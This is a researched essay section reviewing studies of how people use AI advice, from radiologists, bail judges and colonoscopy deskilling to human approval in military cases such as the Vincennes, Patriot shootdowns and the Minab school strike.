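Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, argue that these experiments underestimate what people can do with an AI adviser. They re-examined all 74 studies behind the meta-analysis, some of which contained several experiments. The typical study gave participants 30 cases in a single session, with no practice, and never told them the right answers. Only 10 of the 74 provided outcome feedback, telling participants the correct answer after each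 case.

| | Synergy without feedback | Synergy with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All results | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Results where the AI gave explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

The brackets contain 95% credible intervals, the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals. Berger and colleagues found no sign that feedback mattered when the AI gave no explanations.

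They think explanations help mainly when people can check them against outcomes. Suppose an AI often calls hotel reviews fake because they are short. A participant who sees this reason and then learns that many of those reviews were real can start to reject the AI's verdicts on short reviews. Without feedback, the same reason may only make the verdicts more convincing.

This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is correlational because none of the studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. The studies that gave feedback may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis with each of the factors from the original meta-analysis and got effects in the same direction, but this can't rule out differences that nobody recorded. The intervals for both positive estimates in the table also include zero, and the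 figure of 0.30 comes from only 24 results.

Feedback can also teach people something useful without producing synergy. In three studies with case-by-case data, participants learned to side with a better AI when they had informative signals. But someone who learns to copy a better AI on every case only matches it, which raises synergy only to zero. To do better than the AI, she has to learn which kinds of cases it gets wrong. If it is wrong on 10% of cases, she will see about three errors in a session of 30, which is too few to reveal a pattern.

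Doctors see many more cases than that, but their feedback is often late or noisy, and Berger and colleagues note that people learn poorly from such feedback. Their findings therefore support practice on cases with known answers more than waiting for staff to gain experience with the software.

### Radiologists with AI predictions

Most participants in such experiments are not specialists. But Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied 227 professional radiologists, who read chest X-rays of 324 past patients. For some X-rays, the radiologists also saw the AI's estimated probability of each condition, and for some they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have. No definitive test exists for most of these conditions, so the researchers judged every answer against the average opinion of five experienced chest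 specialists.

The AI's AUC was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. Statistically combining its predictions with the radiologists' own would have raised the AUC to 0.88, so the radiologists' predictions contained information that the AI's did not. When the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, they moved their own estimates about 18% of the way towards them, but on average their accuracy did not improve. Having the clinical history did reduce their average error, by 4%.

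On average, the gains and losses cancelled out. The AI's predictions made radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and less accurate when it was uncertain. The predictions also made radiologists less accurate in cases where, without the AI, they had been confident that the condition was absent.

Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own. They also treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image. The researchers described the radiologists' estimates with the equation

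log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + d × log(odds from own reading).

For an ideal reader, b and d would both be 1, and the likelihood ratio would account for the overlap between the two readings. In the best-fitting model, b was 0.26, d was 0.88 and the likelihood ratio did not account for the overlap.

Ignoring the overlap can move an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and estimates a 30% chance that a patient has it, and the AI then estimates 20%. Because 20% is above the base rate, the AI's prediction looks like evidence for the condition, with a likelihood ratio of 2.25. A radiologist who treats it as separate evidence, with the weights above, raises her estimate to 37%. But the AI based its lower estimate on the same shadow, so hers should probably fall.

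Giving the AI too little weight would not by itself cause this kind of harm. A radiologist who adjusts her estimate in the right direction, but not far enough, still improves it.

With the AI's help, 48% of the radiologists improved. About half would seem to improve by chance even if the AI affected nobody, so this figure doesn't show that nearly half of them know how to use it. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a later analysis in which neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit, so a hospital could not easily choose the right people in advance.

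The proposed solution is to send most cases either to a radiologist without the AI or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who sees its predictions, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes. This conclusion depends on the specialists' opinion being a good standard, because if the specialists and the AI both missed an abnormality, the AI's answer would count as correct. The conclusion also may not apply to other AI products. In the Swedish MASAI trial, screening with AI support found more cancers than standard reading by two radiologists, although the trial did not test the AI alone.

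### Judges who override a risk score

The radiologists knew they were reading old cases for a study, whereas bail judges receive an algorithm's advice on real decisions and often reject it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines bail decisions in a large American city. Judges there decide whether to release defendants before trial, and by law they may consider only the risk of misconduct, which means missing a court date or committing a new offence. The algorithm scores this risk and recommends release or detention.

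The overrides are hard to evaluate because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. However, the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so the judges saw similar defendants, but some released many more than others. For defendants up to a given risk score, the researchers compared misconduct rates across strict and lenient judges. They then extended the trend to a hypothetical judge who released everyone, to estimate the misconduct rate for the whole group, including those detained.

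They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct would have followed from releasing the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who overrode the algorithm only because she was more lenient would match the algorithm's result, so the comparison measures a judge's skill in choosing whom to release.

On average, the judges' overrides increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the remaining 10% did better. Nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random.

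The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the other judges, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a court could not identify the better judges by counting overrides. The two groups also had similar experience, though fewer of the better judges had worked in law enforcement. The main difference seems to be how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the other judges gave more to demographic factors such as race.

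The less successful judges also reacted more strongly to dramatic events. After hearing the case of a defendant accused of committing a serious violent offence while on release, they became much more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants. The extra detentions did not measurably reduce misconduct. The researchers describe their evidence on the judges' reasoning as suggestive, but it fits Meehl's point that overrides fail when people see too many exceptions.

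The main estimates depend on extending a trend to defendants whom no judge released, although other ways of handling these defendants gave similar results. The results were also similar when Angelova and colleagues counted only new violent crimes, which some judges may care about more than missed court dates.

Overrides do not always reflect poor judgement. Angelova and colleagues cite research in which managers who often overrode a hiring algorithm hired worse staff. But they also cite research showing that doctors and their close relatives follow drug guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they know more about when the guidelines don't apply.

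Judges may also follow advice for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail decisions made with and without a recommendation. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common in marginal cases. Albright's results suggest that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, who might, for example, expect less blame if she followed it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before the vote, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Misconduct hardly changed, so these judges followed the algorithm more often without using it more effectively.

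### Rare and severe cases

Average accuracy counts every error equally, so a person with an AI adviser can be less accurate than the AI alone and still be safer. Suppose an ordinary error does one unit of harm and a catastrophic error does 1,000. In 10,000 cases, the AI alone makes 300 ordinary errors and five catastrophic ones, which do 5,300 units of harm. When a person makes the final decision with the AI's advice, there are 500 ordinary errors but only two catastrophic ones, which do 2,500 units. If the catastrophic counts were reversed, with two for the AI alone and five with the person, the person would make both kinds of error more common. The averages in the meta-analysis can't show which of these cases is closer to the truth.

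Only a very large study could show a difference in rare catastrophic errors. Researchers would need about 61,000 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between five and two such errors per 10,000 cases. Some experiments in the meta-analysis used as few as 15 images. Researchers can add more rare cases, but participants then see them far more often than they would at work and may become more watchful.

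Experiments on past records also leave out facts that nobody wrote down, which are the ones most likely to be "broken legs" that justify overriding the algorithm. This could make people look less useful than they are. But the bail judges had information that the algorithm lacked, and most of them used it badly. Their reaction to a single violent offence suggests that people may be especially likely to override an algorithm mistakenly soon after a severe outcome.

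Famous cases can't settle the question either, because people remember them for their outcomes and nobody has counted the forgotten ones. Stanislav Petrov and the Tupolev crew near Überlingen both thought they had information that the machine lacked. Petrov rejected a missile warning and was right, while the crew rejected a TCAS advisory and died.

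## Which ways of presenting advice help people use it well?

The radiologists and bail judges in the previous section had accurate advice and still used it badly. An organisation can change when the advice appears, what comes with it, which cases get it and how staff practise with it. These are easier to change than how staff think. Researchers have tested several such changes, mostly using written cases and online volunteers.

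### Judging before seeing the advice

A doctor who sees the software's diagnosis first may look only for signs that fit it. If she has to record her own diagnosis first, she has to examine the evidence, and if the two diagnoses differ, she knows that at least one is wrong. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing, because it makes a person think at the moment of decision. Making her wait for the advice, or ask for it, may have the same effect.

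In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested all three versions on 199 online workers. They looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI helped them, but on a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something else. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to give their own answer, click a button or wait 30 seconds before seeing them.

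| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing undid a little under half of the harm from wrong advice, but it didn't improve accuracy across all the meals, which implies that people also rejected some good advice. By calculation, when the AI was right, people found the ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it. The three versions of forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show that answering first works better than waiting.

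Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. They also trusted these designs slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them, though both differences could be due to chance. Across all the designs, the people who most liked and trusted the system did worse when it was wrong. A hospital that chose a design by surveying its staff could therefore pick the one that produces more over-reliance.

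Buçinca and colleagues also report that forcing helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than it helped others. The difference appeared in getting the complete answer, including the best substitute, which few people did under any design. But both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient.

The other drawback is delay. A 30-second wait on each of 100 alerts would take 50 minutes of a ward's day, and a pilot who hears "climb" from TCAS II has no time to record a judgement first. However, recording a first judgement also lets a hospital measure how often people change a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the advice.

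Some evidence favours giving the advice early. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which computer suggestions improved doctors' diagnoses when they came before the doctors had formed hypotheses but hardly helped afterwards. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians who saw the language model's opinion first also scored slightly higher than those who saw it second. The best order may depend on the likely error. Early suggestions can help a doctor who would never have thought of the right disease, but a radiologist who can read the scan well unaided has less to gain from them and more to lose if they are wrong.

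### Adding an explanation

Designers hope that showing people the software's reasons will help them notice when those reasons are bad. Bansal, Wu and colleagues tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), using tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that people had a real chance of improving on the AI's answers. Participants answered the law school admission questions described earlier or judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive.

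Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which for the reviews meant highlighting the words or sentences that supported the answer. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who had the AI's help were right 89% of the time when they saw only its answer and confidence, and 88% when the most influential words were also highlighted. Explanations made no significant difference on the other two tasks either, even when a human expert wrote them.

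The averages combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law school questions, an explanation of the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. In other words, it made the answer more convincing whether or not it was correct. Participants learned the right answer after each question, so these experiments had the combination of feedback and explanations that looked promising in the reanalysis by Berger and colleagues. They did produce synergy, but the explanations did not cause it.

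Bansal and colleagues also tried giving people reasons for the AI's two most likely answers when its confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often on those questions, as intended, but they still had to work out which answer was right, and their final accuracy did not improve.

Explanations have also failed to protect clinicians from a consistently biased model. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure, an inability to get enough oxygen into the blood or clear carbon dioxide from it. The clinicians judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians saw the AI's predictions with image-based explanations and 231 saw the predictions alone.

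Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that clinicians' accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above their unaided baseline when they used the standard model with its explanations. Predictions from a systematically biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations did not undo the harm. This fits Rudin's objection to heat maps, and an interpretable model might have exposed the bias more clearly.

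Explaining an AI's reading of an image may add little to doctors' accuracy, even when the model is sound. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw which areas of the scan had influenced the AI. The second increase was not statistically significant.

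Language models can explain their advice in prose, and the results look better at first. Spitzer and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases with scans. One group worked without a model, and the others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats.

| Format of the advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no advice | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
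| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (could be chance) | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses with short reasons | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 points (could be chance) | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors find the model's mistakes. But the prompts that produced the three formats also changed the model's answers, so the groups received advice of different quality. With only 20 cases, one more correct answer from the model can add up to five percentage points to a group's accuracy. When the researchers kept only the cases where every format was equally right or equally wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect. They argue that this removes the cases where advice matters most. Step-by-step reasoning still did better in another analysis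 that adjusted for the model's errors.

The last column of the table is harder to reconcile with their conclusion. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw almost none. When the diagnosis was right but the reasoning contained an error, they still followed the diagnosis 94% of the time, compared with 91% when the reasoning was sound. They may have recognised the right diagnosis without the reasoning, but these figures are not evidence that they checked the steps.

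The list of five did worst, although doctors are trained to consider several diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options looks complete, so people stop thinking about what it omits. Software that lists possibilities should therefore at least include a visible "none of these" option.

### Staying silent when unsure

Software could reduce the damage from wrong advice by withholding the advice most likely to be wrong. In this approach, which engineers call selective prediction, the software gives advice only when its confidence is above some threshold and otherwise leaves the case to the person. Developers usually test this by simulation, combining the software's answers where it is confident with answers people gave without any software for the remaining cases. This assumes that a person who is told "no advice" makes the same decision they would have made without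 the software.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption on 259 clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, again with cases of respiratory failure. Each clinician treated three patients without software and then six with it. For those six, the researchers randomly assigned some clinicians to see all the predictions and others to see the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong predictions and a few right ones. The table covers only the decisions for which the software's prediction was wrong or on the list to be withheld.

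| | No software | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a condition the patient did not have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Failed to treat a condition the patient had | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Silence removed almost all of the unnecessary treatment that the wrong predictions had caused, but none of the missed treatment. It left more patients without treatment they needed than having no software did. Whether silence is a good idea therefore depends on what a hospital does now. A hospital that already shows every prediction would reduce unnecessary treatment without increasing missed treatment, whereas a hospital with no software would miss more cases on these difficult decisions by adopting this approach. Jabbour and colleagues point out that failing to treat may do more harm than overtreating in respiratory failure.

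Every clinician in the study saw the cases without software first, so tiredness may explain part of the difference from that baseline. The main significance tests compare each arrangement only with no software, so the five-point gain from withholding predictions could be chance. The test also favored withholding, because the researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, and only about 11% of the hidden predictions were right. In real use, software would have to estimate which of its predictions are wrong, and it would hide much more good advice.

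One reason "the model defers to you" could lead a doctor to withhold treatment is that silence from most warning systems is good news. On a ward where 10% of patients have the condition, if the alarm with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 stays quiet, the chance that a patient has it falls to about 1.2%. Silence from software that abstains when a case is uncertain can instead make illness more likely. If it abstains on 20% of ill patients and 10% of the others because illness makes the test results harder to interpret (these numbers are invented), its silence doubles the odds of illness, and the chance rises from 10% to 18%. A doctor used to the ordinary alarm would lower her estimate when she should raise it.

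Another possible reason is that the software withheld only some of its predictions. If it shows a high score for heart failure and defers on pneumonia, heart failure is the diagnosis that comes to mind. Clearer wording may not fix this, because the clinicians had to confirm before they started that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" when it deferred.

Familiarity with such tools might help. When the software deferred, missed treatments were 2 points above the baseline among clinicians who had used decision support before, compared with 13 points among those who had not. But the experienced users were also older and more likely to be physicians, and the study was too small to separate the effects of experience, age and profession.

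### Sending each case to the person or the machine

A silence rule looks only at how likely the machine is to be wrong. It can hand a case to someone who is even more likely to be wrong. Learning to defer is a method that estimates both. For a case x, let m(x) be the probability that the machine errs and h(x) the probability that the person does. The rule sends the case to the person if

h(x) < m(x),

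and otherwise leaves it to the machine. If a miss and a false alarm do different amounts of harm, the designer replaces each probability with the expected harm. She can also add the cost of the person's time to the left-hand side.

Here is an invented example with 1,000 scans.

| Type of scan | Number | Errors if the software decides | Errors if the doctor decides | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
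| Clear | 700 | 35 (5%) | 70 (10%) | Software |
| Blurred | 200 | 60 (30%) | 40 (20%) | Doctor |
| Metal implant in view | 100 | 25 (25%) | 40 (40%) | Software |

The software alone makes 120 errors and the doctor alone makes 150. If each type of scan goes to whichever makes fewer errors on it, the total falls to 100. A rule that turns the software off whenever its error rate is above 20% would also send the implant scans to the doctor, and the total would be 115.

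To estimate h(x), the hospital needs the doctor's own decisions on many cases of each type, along with the right answers. Measuring an error rate of 20% to within 5 percentage points takes about 250 blurred scans, and the hospital would need that many for each doctor if their skills differ. Old records may not help, because if the doctor could see the software's advice when she decided, they don't show what she would have decided without it.

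Clinicians missed more when the software deferred to them than when they had no software, so estimating h(x) from decisions made without software may give too low a value. The hospital should measure doctors on cases they know the software has handed over. Jabbour and colleagues cite an experiment by Bondi and colleagues, on a conservation task, in which deferral did reduce the harm from inaccurate AI. But its participants saw either all of the AI's output or none of it, so they never had to fill the gaps in a partial answer.

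The rule also goes out of date when the doctor's skill changes. Suppose she gets tired of reading nothing but blurred scans, and her error rate on them rises from 20% to 35%. The combined total becomes 130 errors, more than the software makes alone. She might instead improve with practice on hard cases, and then the rule should send her more of them. The hospital can't detect a change in her skill on clear scans, because she no longer reads any. To keep its estimates current, it has to send her a random sample of every type of scan, including those the software usually decides.

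Software that handles some cases without human review is making decisions rather than giving advice. In the Swedish MASAI trial, at least one radiologist read every mammogram, so none was left to the software alone.

### Practising on the machine's mistakes

Every arrangement described so far works better if the person knows where the machine tends to fail. General training doesn't seem to be enough. The doctors in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had taken a 20-hour AI literacy course, but wrong advice still lowered their scores. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical research in which interventions at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than courses about bias did.

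Practice on cases with known answers may help people reject wrong advice. In Shaw and Nave's third chatbot experiment, people who were told the right answer after each problem and paid for accuracy rejected wrong advice about twice as often as the others. The participants were volunteers solving puzzles, so the result is weak evidence about how well a radiologist would remember a lesson months later.

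Someone designing a course on when to trust decision-support software has to decide how many of the software's errors to include. At the true error rate, a short course would contain too few errors to show a pattern. If the designer puts ten errors in 30 practice cases, participants may conclude that the software is wrong a third of the time and reject good advice at work. The designer should tell them the true error rate and use the extra errors to teach which kinds of cases the software is more likely to get wrong.

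### Losing the skill to check

Regular use of software may also weaken the skill a person needs to catch its errors. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The 19 doctors in the study had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

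The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without the software, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found an adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The rate may have dropped because doctors came to wait for the software's marks instead of searching. In an eye-tracking study that Zhou cites, doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the screen when the software was on.

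Zhou criticizes the study's design. The study was observational, and the published account does not make clear whether chance alone determined which later patients were examined without the software. If doctors tended to use it on patients more likely to have adenomas, the remaining patients would have had fewer of them. The study also did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that seasonal changes could matter over such short periods.

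One known difference between the groups should have raised the later group's detection rate rather than lowered it, because that group contained more men, who were more likely to have adenomas. However, the number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy did not change, so if the doctors did lose some skill, they may have mostly become worse at finding less dangerous growths.

A later trial in Norway found no clear loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The outcome was the share of patients in whom the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

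| | Before | With software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while it was on. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its baseline, once the researchers adjusted for differences between individual doctors.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other patients when researchers measured their unaided performance, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using the software. Their trial also excluded polyps under 5 mm, where a decline might be easiest to see. For experienced doctors, the trial's confidence interval is compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly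 as large as the fall in the Polish study. The trial is reassuring about large, lasting losses, but a hospital that uses the software on only some patients is in the same situation as the Polish doctors.

Whether such a hospital finds more adenomas overall depends on how often it uses the software. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with software and 36.7% without it. If the software raises detection by 8 percentage points when it is on, and regular use lowers detection by 6 points when it is off, the hospital finds more adenomas only if it uses the software in more than about 43% of colonoscopies. These figures come from different countries and patients, so the threshold is only illustrative. The 8 points may also be too high, because Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some doctors in the trials' comparison groups had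 lost skill by using the software on other patients.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation". A doctor who no longer has to scan every frame can focus more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills that doctors need when the software is absent or wrong. They propose regular sessions with the software switched off, and separate records of performance with and without it. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that rigorous trials should come next.

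Separate records would be slow to show a decline. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 22%, a hospital needs about 800 unassisted colonoscopies before the change and another 800 after. It could collect that many for a whole department, but could hardly do so for each doctor.

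## Does human approval amount to control of the decision?

Doctors, judges and commanders make the final decision when using most of the systems described so far. Their approval determines who is formally responsible, but they control the decision only if they would have refused a bad recommendation.

Suppose software proposes 1,000 military targets and 20 of them are wrong. One officer rejects 15 of the wrong targets and 49 of the right ones. She approves 936, of which five (0.5%) are wrong. A second officer rejects one of the wrong targets and 49 of the right ones. He approves 950, of which 19 (2%) are wrong, the same share as in the original list. Both officers satisfy a rule that a human must approve every strike, and both reject dozens of targets, but only the first officer's review makes the list more accurate.

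### Correct data, misread

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and displays them to the crew. The captain decided to fire. A Navy inquiry under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, the *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), compared what the crew remembered with what Aegis had recorded.

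Crew members had told the captain that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, but the recordings show it climbing steadily along a commercial route. One man had reported a transponder code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, but the recordings contain only a civilian code for this aircraft. The investigators thought he might have left his equipment pointed at the airport, which military aircraft also used, and picked up a signal from one of them. The inquiry concluded that once the crew believed they were facing an F-14, some of them unconsciously distorted later readings to fit that belief. It called this "scenario fulfillment".

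The machine's data were therefore largely correct, but its display made the mistake easier to make. Altitude appeared as a number on a small screen, so a crew member had to compare successive numbers to tell whether an aircraft was rising or falling. The ship was also in a gun battle with Iranian boats, and the captain had less than four minutes between hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. The captain of a nearby frigate, who was watching the same aircraft, had judged it harmless.

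The captain of the Vincennes had full authority to hold fire, and he used his own judgement. But the people who reported the facts to him had misread them. People placed between a machine and a decision-maker can introduce errors as well as catch them.

### One minute to overrule a Patriot

The Patriot air-defence system classifies radar tracks and recommends which ones to shoot down. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the system itself was wrong in two shootings, which killed two British airmen in a Tornado on 23 March and an American pilot in an F/A-18 on 2 April.

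*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) gives the British Ministry of Defence's findings on the first shooting. The software had classified the returning Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Its criteria were too broad because they covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado's identification transponder had probably failed, so it did not answer the battery's query. The battery crew thought a missile was heading for them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. According to the inquiry, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as it changed course if the crew had waited.

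The crew made the final decision with almost no way to check the machine's classification. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace that other units had. Their training had covered generic threats but not how to recognise false alarms.

The Defense Science Board, a panel of Pentagon advisers, reported in *Patriot System Performance* (2005) that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach suits a heavy missile attack. But in 2003, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had misclassified one sortie in 10,000, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles. The panel recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which would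 require new software, displays and training.

In the second shooting, according to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), nobody gave an order to fire. An officer told a battery to bring its launchers to "ready" to prepare for an engagement, but the battery was in automatic mode and launched at once. Formally, this launch was automatic, while the Tornado shooting was a human decision made on the system's advice. The difference was small for the aircrews, because the battery crew that decided to fire on the Tornado had neither the time nor the information to decide differently.

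### A chatbot's claim in a standard report

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN reported the episode on 18 September, citing four unnamed sources (The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, 2026).

Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that an analyst asked a chatbot about information on the ship's manifest from Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public sources with secret intercepted communications and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. Military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials examined the report more closely,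 discovered how the analyst had produced it, and stopped the operation.

The second use of AI may have done more damage than the first. A commander who knew that the claim came from a chatbot could have asked somebody to read the manifest, but in the standard format the claim looked like the conclusion of an analyst who had already read it. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* notes that commanders treated the report as accurate.

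Responsibility for the near-miss is therefore spread across three levels. The chatbot was wrong, the analyst did not catch the error, and the organisation had no reliable way to mark or check intelligence written with the help of AI. CNN's sources said similar errors had happened before. According to Știrile ProTV's Romanian account of the CNN story, *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, some senior intelligence officials also blamed pressure on analysts to produce reports faster, and several sources said young analysts were especially likely to trust the tools.

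Human review did stop the boarding, so the case is partial evidence in favour of such review. But that review included checking the report's source. An officer who read only the report could have considered it for hours and still approved the operation.

It is unclear how close the ship came to being boarded. Everything public about the episode comes from CNN's unnamed sources, and other news accounts repeat CNN without independent confirmation. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The claim that the report "almost started a war" is one source's opinion.

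### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound.

The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation, which the Los Angeles Times ran as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It relies on unnamed officials, some of them directly involved in the inquiry, and some of its claims are much better supported than others.

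| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base by about 2017 | Commercial satellite images |
| The military still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility | Officials involved in the inquiry |
| An analyst noted changes to the site in 2019, in a system not connected to the main targeting database | Unnamed officials |
| No specialist in preventing civilian harm reviewed the site | Officials involved in the inquiry |
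| Some staff expected the Maven targeting software to flag outdated intelligence | Officials involved in the inquiry, who could not explain the expectation |
| Maven malfunctioned or chose the school by its own error | No public evidence; its maker denies fault |

Palantir's Maven Smart System combines more than 150 kinds of data and helps staff prepare and coordinate strikes. It received the school's outdated classification along with other possible targets, and recommended the site as one of the targets for the first day. A program that correctly processes a false database entry will still recommend the wrong building, so the recommendation does not show that the software failed. Palantir says it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

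The claim that staff relied too much on Maven is compatible with Palantir's denial. If staff thought the software checked the age of the intelligence, and it didn't, then nobody was checking it. Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. The addition suggests that the earlier version lacked such a check, though it doesn't prove that the new one would have saved the school.

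The age of the photographs is less clear. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times finding that targeting officials used satellite images about seven years old, which did not show the school. But commercial images from 2018 already show painted walls and a football pitch at the site. The military's images may have been older than reported or less detailed, or the staff may have overlooked what was in them.

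The Pentagon had also weakened other checks. Officials told Bloomberg that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by roughly 90%, and that the team at Central Command, which ran the attack, had shrunk from ten people to one. The military had also decided not to involve that team in planning. It is unclear from Bloomberg's account whether a review would have raised doubts about the site. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), an article in a law and policy journal, mentions reporting that commanders had bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence. If that is right, the failure to act on information was a bigger problem than a lack of it.

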